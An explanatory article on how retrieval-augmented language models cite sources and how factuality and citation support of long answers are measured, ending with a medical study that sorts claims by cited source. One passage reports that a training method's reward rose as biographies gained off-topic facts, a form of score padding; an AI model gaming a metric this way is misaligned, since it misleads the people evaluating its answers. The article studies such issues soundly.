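# Retrieved evidence and the factuality of long LLM answers: relevant, irrelevant, self-generated and missing sources

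## How a language model answers from documents

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) answers questions with a large language model, a program trained on a huge body of text to continue whatever text it receives. A search step first fetches passages that resemble the question and places them in the prompt, the text that the model continues. The model then writes an answer and, in many systems, cites a passage for each statement. Checking whether the statements are true is separate from checking whether the cited passages support them.

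*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method under that name, connecting a text-generating model to a searchable copy of Wikipedia. Search is now built into the main assistants. ChatGPT offers it on every plan and to people who have not signed in (OpenAI help page, *Searching the web with ChatGPT*), and Anthropic extended it to all Claude plans in May 2025 (*Claude can now search the web*, 2025).

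### One question, step by step

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, who plays the Joker in the Batman film *The Dark Knight*. Their system is simple enough to follow from start to finish.

Before any question arrived, Khan and Bhuyan cut Wikipedia articles into passages of roughly 100 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), producing 40,791 passages for the set of questions that includes this one. When the question comes in, a ranking formula called BM25 scores each passage by the words it shares with the question, and the system keeps the five highest-scoring passages. These are usually called the top *k* passages, where *k* is the number the designer chooses to keep. Passage 1 came from the article on Heath Ledger and states that he played the Joker in Christopher Nolan's 2008 film. Passage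 4 was a plot summary of a Batman television episode, "Christmas with the Joker", and contains neither Ledger's name nor the film's.

Many systems rank documents by meaning instead of shared words. *The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2024) describes the common version, in which a neural network turns the question *q* and each document *d* into vectors, or lists of numbers. The document's score is their dot product, *s*(*q*, *d*) = **q** · **d**, which is larger when the two vectors point the same way. Whether a system compares words or meaning, the score measures how closely a passage resembles the question, not whether it answers the question or is true. An episode summary about the Joker can therefore be retrieved alongside an article about the right actor.

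Khan and Bhuyan's prompt then tells the model to use only the numbered passages, end every sentence with exactly one citation, and reply "I don't know" if the passages don't provide enough information. The model answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in the film and ended the sentence with a 1 in square brackets. It generated the 1 the same way as the words before it, one token at a time, each a likely continuation of the text so far. No separate mechanism records which passage the sentence came from. Some systems instead add citations afterwards. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, point out that when a second search adds the sources to a finished answer, those citations cannot reflect how the model arrived at it.

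Commercial assistants can repeat these steps. OpenAI's developer guide to web search describes a model that decides whether to search, and reasoning models that can open a page, look for a phrase in it and refine their searches as they read. The search terms may differ from the user's words. In an example from the help page, a researcher asks for the latest on drugs that target CCR8 for cancer, and ChatGPT might send a search provider "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025". The developer guide also distinguishes the pages an answer cites from the full list of pages the model consulted, which is often longer, so readers usually see only part of the material that went into the prompt.

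### Passages or memory

Passage 1 contains the answer to the Joker question, and many of the texts in the model's training data almost certainly did too. A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from training alone, named after its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A closed-book answer, written without documents or search, draws only on this knowledge. When the prompt includes documents, the model can draw on both the documents and its parametric knowledge, even within a single sentence.

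Lewis and colleagues already saw this in their first system. On one set of questions, it was right 11.8% of the time when no retrieved document contained the correct answer. A system that can only copy answers from documents would have scored zero on those questions. Some of the correct answers may have come from clues in the documents rather than from memory. In a more direct test of memory, they gave the text-writing half of the system the opening words "The Sun" and no documents, and it completed the title of Hemingway's novel *The Sun Also Rises*.

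The finished text does not show whether the model took a claim from a document or from its training. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a model might take "Berlin" from a document that names the capital of Germany, and cite that document. It might also produce "Berlin" from training and then cite the document because it matches. They call the second case post-rationalization, and the two outputs are identical, including the citation. Khan and Bhuyan stress that nothing looks wrong on the surface, because the answer is right and the citation points to a real passage. To tell the cases apart, researchers have to alter the passages and run the model again. A reader with only the answer and its sources can check whether the claim is true and whether the source supports it, but not what the model relied on.

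### True and supported are different things

A claim is one checkable statement from a longer answer. It is factual if it is true, whatever source the answer cites for it. It is supported by a given source if that source alone backs it.

The standard definition of support comes from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021), which calls it attribution. A source passage *P* supports a sentence *s* if an ordinary reader would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, to the statement "According to *P*, *s*", even if the wording differs. The paper gives the example "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released", paired with a passage that gives his birth date as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968. The passage doesn't state his age, but a reader can calculate it from the dates,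 so the passage supports the sentence. The shorter sentence "He was 25 years old" can't be tested until someone specifies who "he" is and what time the sentence refers to, and answers written in running prose contain many sentences like that.

Rashkin and colleagues deliberately excluded truth from the definition and left source quality to other tests. A statement can therefore be true or false whether or not the source supports it. The examples below are invented, except that the Eiffel Tower did open in 1889.

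| | The cited page backs the claim | The cited page does not back the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **The claim is true** | "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889", cited to a history of the tower that gives that year | "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889", cited to a page about its lifts that gives no opening date |
| **The claim is false** | "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1899", cited to a travel page that misprints the year as 1899 | "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1899", cited to a history that gives 1889 |

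A check of citations alone will miss the error from the misprinted travel page. As Wallat and colleagues point out, a wrong answer can carry a correct citation when the document itself is false. With the page about lifts, the answer gives the right date, but a reader who follows the link won't find it there and may conclude that it is made up. A system could do well on factual correctness and badly on citation support, or the reverse, so a single figure for "accuracy" is hard to interpret without knowing which one it measures.

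Truth and support are closer in practice than their definitions suggest, because anyone judging whether a claim is true has to look it up somewhere. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had people check model-written biographies against Wikipedia. Strictly, this measured support from a reference that the researchers chose and trusted, whereas a citation check uses the page that the answer itself cites. Terms also vary between papers. Wallat and colleagues note that earlier papers use "answer faithfulness" for what is here called support, and they reserve "citation faithfulness" for citations to a document that both supports the statement and actually influenced it.

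### What can stand behind a claim

Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, used citation marks to sort the claims in medical answers by source: a relevant passage, an irrelevant passage, a self-generated reference, or no reference.

Studies test relevance in different ways. Kim and colleagues started with a reference answer to each question, broken into statements, some of which a correct answer must contain. They counted a passage as relevant if it fully or partly supported at least one of those required statements. Studies of short factual questions can use a simpler test. Cuconasu and colleagues counted a passage as relevant if it contained the correct answer and gave useful context for it.

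Both tests compare the passage with the question and its reference answer, not with the claim that cites it. Suppose a patient asks how much of a drug is safe to take, and the model names the drug's manufacturer in one sentence, citing a passage about that company. The passage supports the sentence, but it is irrelevant under Kim and colleagues' test because no required statement concerns the manufacturer. A claim "backed by an irrelevant passage" is therefore not necessarily unsupported or false.

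A self-generated reference is a source that the model cites but that was not among the passages in the prompt. It may be a real publication that the model knows from training, or an invented one. Systems with search can also produce such references. The models that Kim and colleagues tested were given sixteen passages and still added sources of their own.

A claim without a citation may come from parametric knowledge, or the model may have taken it from a passage and left out the citation. Wallat and colleagues give an example of misplaced citations. Asked how long Gabby was in a coma in *The Choice*, a model attaches five citations to the words "novel" and "the choice", which give the reader no new information, and none to "three months", the fact the question asked for. The answer would look well sourced if judged by its number of citations.

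### Unhelpful passages and false ones

Cuconasu and colleagues divide irrelevant passages into distracting ones, which are on the question's topic but lack the answer, and random ones, which have nothing to do with the question. If someone asks the color of Napoleon's horse, a passage about the color of Joséphine's horse is distracting. In their experiments, they used the highest-ranked search results that lacked the answer as distracting passages and selected the others at random from the whole collection. For the Joker question, the summary of "Christmas with the Joker" is distracting, and a passage on soil chemistry would be random.

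The same paper is best known for the surprising finding that adding random documents to the prompt could raise accuracy. Mazuryk and Aliannejadi (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, reproduced the effect in the original setup, but it weakened or disappeared after small changes to the prompt and to the limit on answer length. The distinction between distracting and random passages is useful even if random documents do not reliably raise accuracy.

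*The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) treats irrelevant passages as distracting a model to different degrees. A model asked when Abraham Lincoln was born might be given a passage with his eldest son's birth date, which has the same form as the correct answer. Other passages contain a wrong answer without asserting it, as in "It is a common misconception that students do not pay tax on earnings". Amiraz and colleagues also found that irrelevant passages near the top of the search ranking tend to distract more than those further down. Their explanation is that the features that lead the search step to rank an irrelevant passage highly also make it likely to mislead the model. If so, better search has a drawback as well as benefits, because the irrelevant passages that remain are more misleading.

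A polluted passage stays on topic and may appear to answer the question directly, but someone has altered it to include false or misleading information. In *MIRAGE*, Eletter, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had a language model create such passages by rewriting genuine ones with as few changes as possible. Some rewrites change a single checkable fact, such as a year or a name. Others reverse a statement, so that "was not convicted" becomes "was convicted", or add invented details, such as a committee that never existed. A fourth type consists largely of true statements, selected and framed to lead the reader to the wrong conclusion. For the Joker question, the Heath Ledger article would be a polluted passage if another actor's name replaced his.

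The episode summary contains no evidence for naming any actor, so a careful model can ignore the passage or decline to answer. The altered Ledger article clearly supports the wrong actor, so a model that follows its instructions will repeat the error and cite the article as support. To avoid this, the model would need a second source that contradicts the article, or parametric knowledge that outweighs it.

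Names for these categories vary between papers. *NOVA* (2026) uses "relevant noise" for passages that share the question's topic but lack the answer, "irrelevant noise" for passages completely unrelated to the question, and "counterfactual" for on-topic passages that support a wrong answer. "Relevant noise" is especially confusing, because these passages are irrelevant by every test described above.

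### Why long answers are harder to judge

Much of the research on RAG uses questions with one short answer because they are easier to grade. *DeepSearchQA* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, notes that this format made grading cheap, objective and automatic. Cuconasu and colleagues used questions with answers of at most five tokens and counted a response as correct if it contained any answer on an accepted list. Dates and alternative phrasings still caused some grading problems.

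A long answer can be partly right, so marking it simply as right or wrong loses most of the information about its accuracy. Min and colleagues asked three systems of the time for biographies and broke the results into short statements of one fact each. ChatGPT's biographies averaged about 35 such facts. Sentences averaged 4.4 facts each, and about 40% of sentences mixed facts that Wikipedia supported with facts that it did not. If any error made a whole answer wrong, an answer with two thirds of its facts supported and an answer with a tenth supported would both score zero, as in one of their illustrations. Testing short answers is also a poor substitute for testing long ones. In all three systems, facts that came later in a biography were wrong more often, and a test with one-line answers cannot detect this pattern.

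Many claims are also hard to label simply true or false. For example, a biography written by Perplexity, a search-based assistant, listed *Cleopatra* (1934) among the actress Julia Faye's notable films. Neither her Wikipedia page nor the film's connects the two. The annotators marked the claim as not supported, correctly under their rules, but a missing mention is weaker evidence against a claim than a page that contradicts it. Some of the errors counted in long answers are claims that the sources don't mention.

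Min and colleagues' score counts only the facts that an answer states, so a model can raise it by stating fewer. Grading for omissions requires a list of what the answer should include, and Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, explain why a fixed list often fails. Two people asked which traditional dishes use a certain ingredient could name entirely different dishes and both answer well. Someone asked how an everyday object reached its modern form could state every milestone correctly and still get the history wrong by putting them out of order. The paper's answer keys therefore include checks such as "mention at least two of the following" and separate checks on sequence. Writing such keys takes far more work than storing one correct string, because people have to decide for each question which facts are essential and which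 are optional.

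## How support and factuality are measured

Researchers grade a long answer by splitting it into claims, dropping those that can't be checked, searching for evidence on the rest, labeling each claim according to that evidence, and adding up the labels. They follow nearly the same steps to check citations, but skip the search and read only the passages that the answer cites. Each step involves choices, and some of them change the final score by more than the difference between the systems being compared.

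### Splitting the answer into claims

The method goes back to FActScore, the measure that Min and colleagues built for their biographies in 2023. An answer's score is the share of its one-fact statements, called atomic facts, that a chosen source backs:

FActScore = supported facts / all facts

A model's score is the average over the questions it answers, so refusals don't count against it. The formula assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the source never contradicts itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia roughly meet these conditions, but many other long answers do not. Having people check the facts was also expensive, at about $4 per biography.

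SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, extended the method beyond biographies in 2024. A language model splits the answer into claims, rewrites each so that it makes sense on its own, discards those it considers irrelevant and checks the rest with Google Search. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found in *VERISCORE* that many of the claims SAFE extracts were not worth checking, such as "3.2 is a number" and "I am 1000% better." SAFE also split one sentence about Longwood House into the claims that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. The first is trivial and the last two overlap, yet each counts as much as any other claim.

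VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state with enough detail about time, place and people to identify it. It skips advice, opinion and fiction. On model-written stories it found 0.03 claims per sentence, compared with 2.31 in continuations of recent nonfiction books. It works through the answer sentence by sentence, and is also given up to three sentences before and one after so that it can replace "he" with a name. Three annotators compared its claim lists with SAFE's and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgments.

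Some sentences can't be split into separate claims without losing their point. Song and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the best martial artists in the world. A checker could confirm both the victory and the reputation and still not know whether the victory solidified the reputation.

VeriScore is still in use as the main metric in *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which runs it with GPT-5. *VeriFastScore* (2025) offers a faster version of VeriScore, and *OpenFActScore* (2025) offers an open-source version of FActScore. Splitting answers into claims is still unstable, even with newer models. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) scored the same answers twice with VeriScore and got identical claim lists for fewer than half of them.

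### Finding evidence for each claim

VeriScore uses each claim as a Google query and gives a language model up to ten results, each with a title, link and short snippet. The model marks the claim as supported only if the results back every part of it and none contradicts it. When people labeled 320 claims this way, they found 55% supported, 2.8% contradicted and the rest inconclusive. Contradictions were so rare that Song and colleagues merged them with the inconclusive cases under the label "unsupported". So an unsupported claim is usually one the search didn't settle. For example, VeriScore labeled as unsupported the claim that Japanese people knew tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, because no snippet mentioned the two together.

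True claims can be rejected because the search misses the evidence or because the grader misreads the evidence it has. To measure the second problem, two researchers from the 2026 comparison labeled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Amatya and colleagues conclude that VeriScore's precision scores are, if anything, too low.

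The source of evidence also affects precision, so figures from different sources are not comparable. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced SAFE's Google search with a search of Wikipedia and reported very little effect. The counts of supported and unsupported claims correlated with SAFE's at 0.93 and 0.82. But when Amatya and colleagues rechecked biographies against each subject's own Wikipedia article instead of the web, precision fell by about twenty points for the models that wrote at length, and their ranking changed. These results do not necessarily conflict, because a high correlation is possible even when every score drops sharply, and one person's article contains much less than the whole of Wikipedia.

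A search can also return a page that contains an error. One of the biographies that Min and colleagues examined included the claim that the film *Kick* brought Sajid Nadiadwala "various debutant director awards." Wikipedia had a sentence supporting this claim, but it also had a table listing a single award, and the news article cited for the sentence did not support it. The annotators caught the error because they read the table and the article. An automatic checker that retrieved only the sentence would probably have accepted the claim, and no later step in the procedure would have corrected the mistake.

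### From labels to a score

FActScore measures precision alone. SAFE introduced a combined score, F1@K, that also rewards quantity, and VeriScore adopted it. If an answer has *S* supported and *N* unsupported claims:

- precision *P* = *S* / (*S* + *N*)
- recall *R* = min(*S* / *K*, 1)
- F1@K = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), or 0 if *S* = 0

*K* is the number of supported claims an answer needs for full recall. For each type of question, VeriScore sets *K* to the median number of claims in the answers from all the tested models.

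An answer with 6 supported and 2 unsupported claims has a precision of 6/8 = 0.75. When *K* is 10, its recall is 6/10 = 0.60 and its F1@10 is 0.67. The table compares this answer with a short, cautious one and a long, less accurate one at different values of *K*. All three answers are invented.

| Answer | Supported | Unsupported | Precision | F1@5 | F1@10 | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 6 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
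| Short and safe | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Long and loose | 14 | 14 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.58 |

The same answers rank differently depending on the measure and the choice of *K*. The short answer scores highest on precision alone. At *K* = 10, the long answer ties with the worked example, even though half of the long answer's claims failed the check, and at *K* = 20 the long answer scores highest.

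The same thing happens with real models. *HalluLens* (2025) reports results for LongFact, a set of prompts asking for long answers. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8, but an F1@64 of only 73.5. GPT-4 Turbo's F1@K was 95.0 at *K* = 64 and 66.4 at *K* = 178. Amatya and colleagues found that a model whose training had pushed it toward one-sentence answers had the highest precision on biographies but the lowest F1@K, averaging 0.4 supported claims per answer. They also found that adding or removing other models from the comparison changed the median, and so *K*, enough to move F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers, which means a published F1@K is hard to interpret without its *K*.

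Recall in this formula counts claims regardless of whether a reader needed them. Min and colleagues give the example of an entirely accurate biography of Mary I of England that explains how she lost her place in the line of succession, but not how she regained it and became queen. Such an answer would get full recall if it included enough other facts.

The opposite problem is padding, or adding claims that are supported but irrelevant to the question. In the 2026 comparison, about two fifths of the long answers contained such claims, and VeriScore counted them toward the score. When Amatya and colleagues filtered out irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on general instructions. These drops are upper bounds, because only 55% of the claims the filter removed were actually irrelevant. Padding is a bigger concern when developers train a model on such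 a score. One training method in the comparison used a reward that rose as a biography gained off-topic facts.

### Checking the citations

The standard for citation checks is Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), a framework from Rashkin and colleagues that tests whether "According to *P*, *s*" holds for a source *P* and a statement *s*. Annotators first read the model's text without its source and decide whether they can tell what it means. If they can, they see the source and decide whether it supports everything in the text. One unsupported detail fails the whole text. Hiding the source at first keeps annotators from using it to work out an unclear "he" or "the band."

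Rashkin and colleagues checked the test by comparing small models that had seen the source document with similar models that had not. About 87% of the interpretable answers from the first group passed, compared with 22 to 25% from the second, so the test clearly detects whether an answer matches its document.

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, automated this check in a benchmark called ALCE. They replaced annotators with an entailment model, a classifier that predicts whether one text follows from another. Its output φ(*p*, *s*) is 1 if it predicts that sentence *s* follows from passage *p*, and 0 otherwise. *C* is the set of passages that *s* cites.

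- **Citation recall**, for each sentence, is 1 if *C* is not empty and φ(all of *C* joined together, *s*) = 1. Otherwise it is 0.
- **Citation precision**, for each citation *c*, is 1 if the sentence has a recall of 1 and *c* is not irrelevant. Otherwise it is 0. A citation is irrelevant if φ(*c*, *s*) = 0 and φ(*C* without *c*, *s*) = 1, meaning that it doesn't back the sentence alone and the other citations manage without it.

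The answer's recall is the average over its sentences, and its precision is the average over its citations.

Suppose an answer has four sentences. The first cites passage 1, which supports it. The second cites passages 2, 4 and 5. Passages 4 and 5 support it only when read together, and passage 2 adds nothing. The third sentence has no citation, and the fourth cites passage 3, which supports the third sentence but not the fourth. Recall is 2/4 = 0.50, because only the first two sentences are supported by the passages they cite. Precision is 3/5 = 0.60, because only passages 1, 4 and 5 help support the sentences that cite them.

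The citation to passage 3 came one sentence late. If it followed the third sentence, recall would be 0.75 and precision 0.80, with the same claims and sources. A human reader might barely notice the difference. ALCE also gives no partial credit, so a passage that supports only one of two facts in a sentence scores no better than an irrelevant one. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

A high citation score does not mean an answer is good. A system can get almost perfect citation scores by copying the top search result and citing it, so ALCE also measures whether the text reads well and covers the reference answer.

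In *CiteEval*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) object to relying on entailment. In one of their examples, an answer explains inertia and cites a science-fiction film script. The script supports the sentence, so the citation passes an entailment check even when the retrieved passages include a physics text that would be a much better source. An entailment check also penalizes sentences that need no citation, such as a repeat of the user's question or arithmetic on numbers given earlier. In their data, 9.3% of statements came from reasoning over earlier parts of the answer.

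Xu and colleagues' annotators saw all the retrieved passages, marked citations to add or delete, and rated each statement's citations from 1 to 5. The entailment-based recall score correlated with these ratings at only 0.41. A recall score that used GPT-4o in place of the entailment model reached 0.61, and Xu and colleagues' own metric, CiteEval-Auto, reached 0.73. Some of that lead comes from the metric's design, which uses the same criteria that the raters were given, including redundancy and credibility. The low correlation for entailment suggests that it measures only part of what people value in a citation. It doesn't show that entailment models are poor at judging support, the narrower task they were built for.

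### People, entailment models and LLM judges

Human judgments set the standard for the other graders, but people don't always agree. Researchers often report agreement as kappa or alpha, statistics on which 0 means the agreement expected by chance and 1 means perfect agreement. When Rashkin and colleagues had annotators judge whether a source backed a text, the annotators reached alphas of 0.69 to 0.79 with each other, but only 0.54 to 0.61 with two of the paper's authors, who were stricter. In one case, the answer said that John Mayer had created a charity fund, and the passage called its subject "mayer" when describing the fund. The annotators accepted this as support, but the authors did not.

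Expertise changes what graders notice. In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) had specialists in seven fields choose between pairs of long answers and explain their choices. The specialists mentioned factuality in 36 of 50 explanations, compared with 20 of 50 from crowdworkers in an earlier study. One expert, comparing two answers about baldness, noted that both omitted genetics. A grader who only checks claims against the supplied documents would have no reason to notice that omission. The specialists still disagreed about which answers were better overall, with kappas of 0.40 to 0.65, partly because they weighed accuracy, completeness and clarity differently.

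Entailment models cost little to run and return the same result each time they check the same claim and evidence, but their accuracy depends heavily on the material. *AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) combines seven datasets of claims and cited evidence, with equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims, so guessing would score about 50. The entailment model that ALCE uses scored 85.2 on short factual answers but 54.5 on questions written by specialists. GPT-4, told to reason first, scored only 59.2 on the specialist questions. Even a version of GPT-3.5 trained for the task averaged only about 80 across the benchmark.

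Li and colleagues examined more than 300 errors that GPT-3.5 made as a grader. In over 66% of them, it had missed a detail or failed to draw a simple inference. Another 26.8% arose because the annotators had seen the entire web page while the model had only an excerpt, so these may be poor evidence of how well it grades.

More recent verifiers include small models trained to check claims against sources. *SEVA* (Yuan, Nian and colleagues, 2026) lists scores on the ClearFacts benchmark of about 84 for ClearCheck-8B and 81.2 for MiniCheck-7B. GPT-4o-mini, a general model that had to explain its verdicts in a fixed format, scored 69.8. Good results on one benchmark may not carry over to another. When Yuan and colleagues retrained their own verifier on examples aimed at its weaknesses, it gained up to 15 points on one test and lost 10 to 14 on another.

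LLM judges have improved considerably since AttributionBench. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared three LLM judges' decisions with people's on whether a source backed a claim. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) had DeepSeek-V4-Flash and two annotators decide whether quotations backed 70 clinical claims fully, partly or not at all. The table compares their results with VeriScore's from the 2026 audit.

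| Study | Automatic grader | Agreement with people | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* | Gemini 3 Flash | 90–95% | 88% |
| | GPT-5.2 | 82–94% | |
| | Grok 4.1 Fast | 80–90% | |
| *Verifiable by Construction* | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89–91% | 91% |
| Amatya and colleagues | VeriScore | 84% | 78% |

*Peerify* (2026), which checks claims in peer reviews, reports a similar figure, with automatic labels matching the human consensus on 90.3% of 300 claims. On such material, the best automatic judges agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. However, the samples are small, and the ranges for GPT-5.2 and Grok show how much the result depends on which person serves as the reference.

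The direction of the errors also seems to have changed. Early judges accepted too much. Min and colleagues found that most of ChatGPT's mistakes were accepting unsupported facts, and on AttributionBench's specialist questions, GPT-4, when not asked to reason first, wrongly accepted 32.8% of all cases and wrongly rejected 8.0%. Several recent judges tend to reject too much instead. In *Verifiable by Construction*, whenever the judge disagreed with either annotator, the judge was stricter. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that one annotator considered supported, though Grok 4.1 Fast was more lenient.

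*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) found that an automatic fact-checker also tended to avoid definite verdicts. Of 62 errors on claims for which the evidence existed, 56 were wrong verdicts made with all of that evidence available, and the most common mistake was to judge the evidence insufficient. These studies use different tasks and data, so they don't establish a clear trend. If the shift holds, though, recent automatic scores are more likely to understate support than to overstate it.

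*LLMpedia* (2026), which grades a model-written encyclopedia, argues that errors on single claims matter less for averages if they cancel out. Its judge had labeled 99 sampled claims as 33 supported, 33 refuted and 33 with insufficient evidence, while a human expert's totals were 37, 24 and 38. The errors cancel fairly well for supported claims but poorly for refuted ones, where the expert's count was more than a quarter lower. It is often hard to tell whether a text contradicts a claim or just doesn't mention it. An average score can still be usable when the verdict on any particular sentence is doubtful.

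Raters also agree less on difficult material. *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026) gave 100 biomedical outputs, chosen to include many hard cases, to two people and two LLM judges. At least three of the four gave the same rating for evidence support on only 45% of the outputs, and one LLM judge rarely matched either person's ratings. The study therefore based its main results on the items where the two people agreed, and did not use an LLM to resolve the others.

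## A medical study that sorts claims by the source they cite

People made almost every judgment in Kim and colleagues' November 2025 study. Eighteen medical experts made 80,502 judgments about the passages a search returned, the references the models cited and the claims in 800 answers. Because these judgments connect each claim to its source, Kim and colleagues could report how often claims were true when a model cited a relevant passage, an irrelevant one or a reference it had generated itself. Such data are scarce. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reviewed 157 studies of RAG in health care and found that 47 tested the search step separately and 22 verified the evidence in fine detail.

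### Questions, answers and judges

Half of the 200 questions came from patients who had used an online consultation service, and each of these has a physician's answer. The other half are multiple-choice questions that imitate the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). Each describes a patient's history, symptoms and test results, and comes with an expert's explanation of the right answer. The reference answers contain 1,925 required statements, nearly ten per question. For the patient questions, these came with the dataset. For the exam questions, GPT-4o extracted statements from the explanations and picked out the essential ones.

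Kim and colleagues tested two models from 2024, GPT-4o and the small open model Llama-3.1-8B. Each model answered every question once without documents and once with the 16 highest-ranked passages from a collection that included PubMed articles, Wikipedia, medical textbooks and clinical guidelines. They retrieved the passages with MedCPT, a retriever trained on PubMed search logs, because it was the most common choice in the 29 medical RAG papers they surveyed.

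The prompt instructed the models to provide numbered citations and a reference list. It also allowed them to cite sources outside the passages, so self-generated references did not break the instructions. GPT-4o then split the answers into claims, removed those that made no factual statement to check, and matched the rest to nearby citation marks. This left 15,970 claims, or about 20 per answer.

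| What the experts judged | Judgments | Agreement (alpha) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a passage supports a required statement | 30,800 | 0.76 |
| Whether a cited reference matches a passage | 26,032 | 0.93 |
| Whether a claim is true | 15,970 | 0.51 |
| Whether an answer contains a required statement | 7,700 | 0.74 |

Nine medical students and graduates judged the passages and references, which account for about 70% of the judgments. Nine residents and clinical fellows judged the content of the answers for truth and completeness. They marked a claim true if it agreed with the reference answer, or if their own expertise or an authoritative source supported it. They marked it false if it contradicted the reference answer or established knowledge, was implausible, or could not be verified, so some of the "false" claims may only lack evidence.

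### What the search returned

On average, 22% of the passages (about 3.5 of the 16) were relevant, and 31% of the questions had no relevant passages. The search did worse on exam questions (15% relevant) than on patient questions (28%), which Kim and colleagues attribute to the many clinical details in the exam questions. Even the top-ranked passage was irrelevant for 63% of the patient questions and 82% of the exam questions. Together, the 16 passages supported only a third of the required statements.

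These figures are low even though the test of relevance was fairly generous. A passage counted as relevant if it at least partly supported one required statement, and the guidelines allowed partial support where a reader would have to add outside knowledge.

### Which passages the models cited

Of the passages GPT-4o cited, 41% were relevant (precision), and it cited 49% of the relevant passages available (recall). Llama's precision was about the same, at 43%, but its recall was only 28%. Both models cited more irrelevant passages than relevant ones, with GPT-4o averaging 2.6 irrelevant and 1.8 relevant passages per question, and Llama 1.6 and 1.2.

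The models do struggle to tell useful passages from useless ones, as Kim and colleagues conclude, but their precision was much higher than the 22% they would get by citing passages at random. GPT-4o cited about half of the relevant passages and only about a fifth of the irrelevant ones. Most of its citations were still to irrelevant passages because the search returned many more of them. When a question had no relevant passages, any citation lowered a model's precision.

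Self-generated references made up 10.2% of GPT-4o's references and 37.8% of Llama's. Of these, the researchers could not verify 13.3% of GPT-4o's and 77.2% of Llama's when they searched online. Many of Llama's had titles, authors or journals that do not exist. Multiplying the two rates shows that unverified self-generated references made up about 1.4% of all GPT-4o's references and 29% of all Llama's.

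The experts checked references only from the answers written with passages, so the study can't show whether retrieval made invented references more or less common. *Enhancing Large Language Models with Domain-specific Retrieval Augment Generation* (2024), an earlier study with some of the same authors, did make that comparison. A model answered 100 consumer questions about eye health with and without retrieval. With retrieval, the share of its references that did not exist fell from 45.3% (of 252) to 18.8% (of 277), and the share with fully correct details rose from 20.6% to 54.5%.

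### Whole answers and single claims

Kim and colleagues scored factuality by answer and by claim. They counted an answer as wrong if it contained any false claim, and they also calculated the share of claims that were true.

With retrieval, the share of answers that contained no errors fell from 68.0% to 62.0% for GPT-4o and from 39.5% to 38.5% for Llama. At the claim level, the declines were 1.6 percentage points for GPT-4o and 1.9 for Llama.

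Whole answers score so much lower than single claims because an answer has many chances to go wrong. If an answer has *n* claims and each is true with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

P(no errors) = *p*ⁿ

With 20 claims and *p* = 0.96, this is 0.96²⁰ ≈ 0.44. A model that gets 24 out of 25 claims right would therefore make at least one error in more than half of its answers. GPT-4o did better than this, with no errors in 62% of its answers. Its cited claims were 95% to 97% true, depending on the source, from which the formula predicts that only 37% to 56% of answers would contain no errors. The likely reason is that errors cluster. A model that misunderstands a question gets several claims wrong in the same answer, which leaves fewer errors in its other answers.

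Which model retrieval hurt more also depends on the measure. With about 20 claims per answer, the claim-level declines amount to roughly one extra false claim in every three answers, slightly more for Llama. But GPT-4o lost 12 error-free answers out of 200, while Llama lost only two. Most of Llama's answers already contained an error, and another error in those doesn't change the whole-answer score. Kim and colleagues also warn against interpreting Llama's smaller drop as robustness.

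The six-point drop is also a difference of only twelve answers, which is weak evidence on its own. If the two sets of 200 answers were independent, the difference between them would have a standard error of almost five points, though asking the same questions in both conditions should reduce that noise. Other results in the same direction make the drop more convincing. On the full set of exam questions from which the researchers drew their sample, retrieval lowered the share of correct choices from 71.1% to 70.5% for GPT-4o and from 49.4% to 45.8% for Llama. In the eye-health study, retrieval raised experts' average rating of how well the answers cited evidence from 1.86 to 2.48, but lowered their average rating of accuracy from 3.52 to 3.23.

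### Factuality by cited source

The table shows how often claims were true in the answers written with passages.

| Source that the model cited for the claim | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant passage | 97.1% | 93.8% |
| Irrelevant passage | 95.2% | 85.5% |
| Self-generated reference | 96.4% | 85.0% |

A fourth group contains claims with no reference, but the paper reports its results only in a chart.

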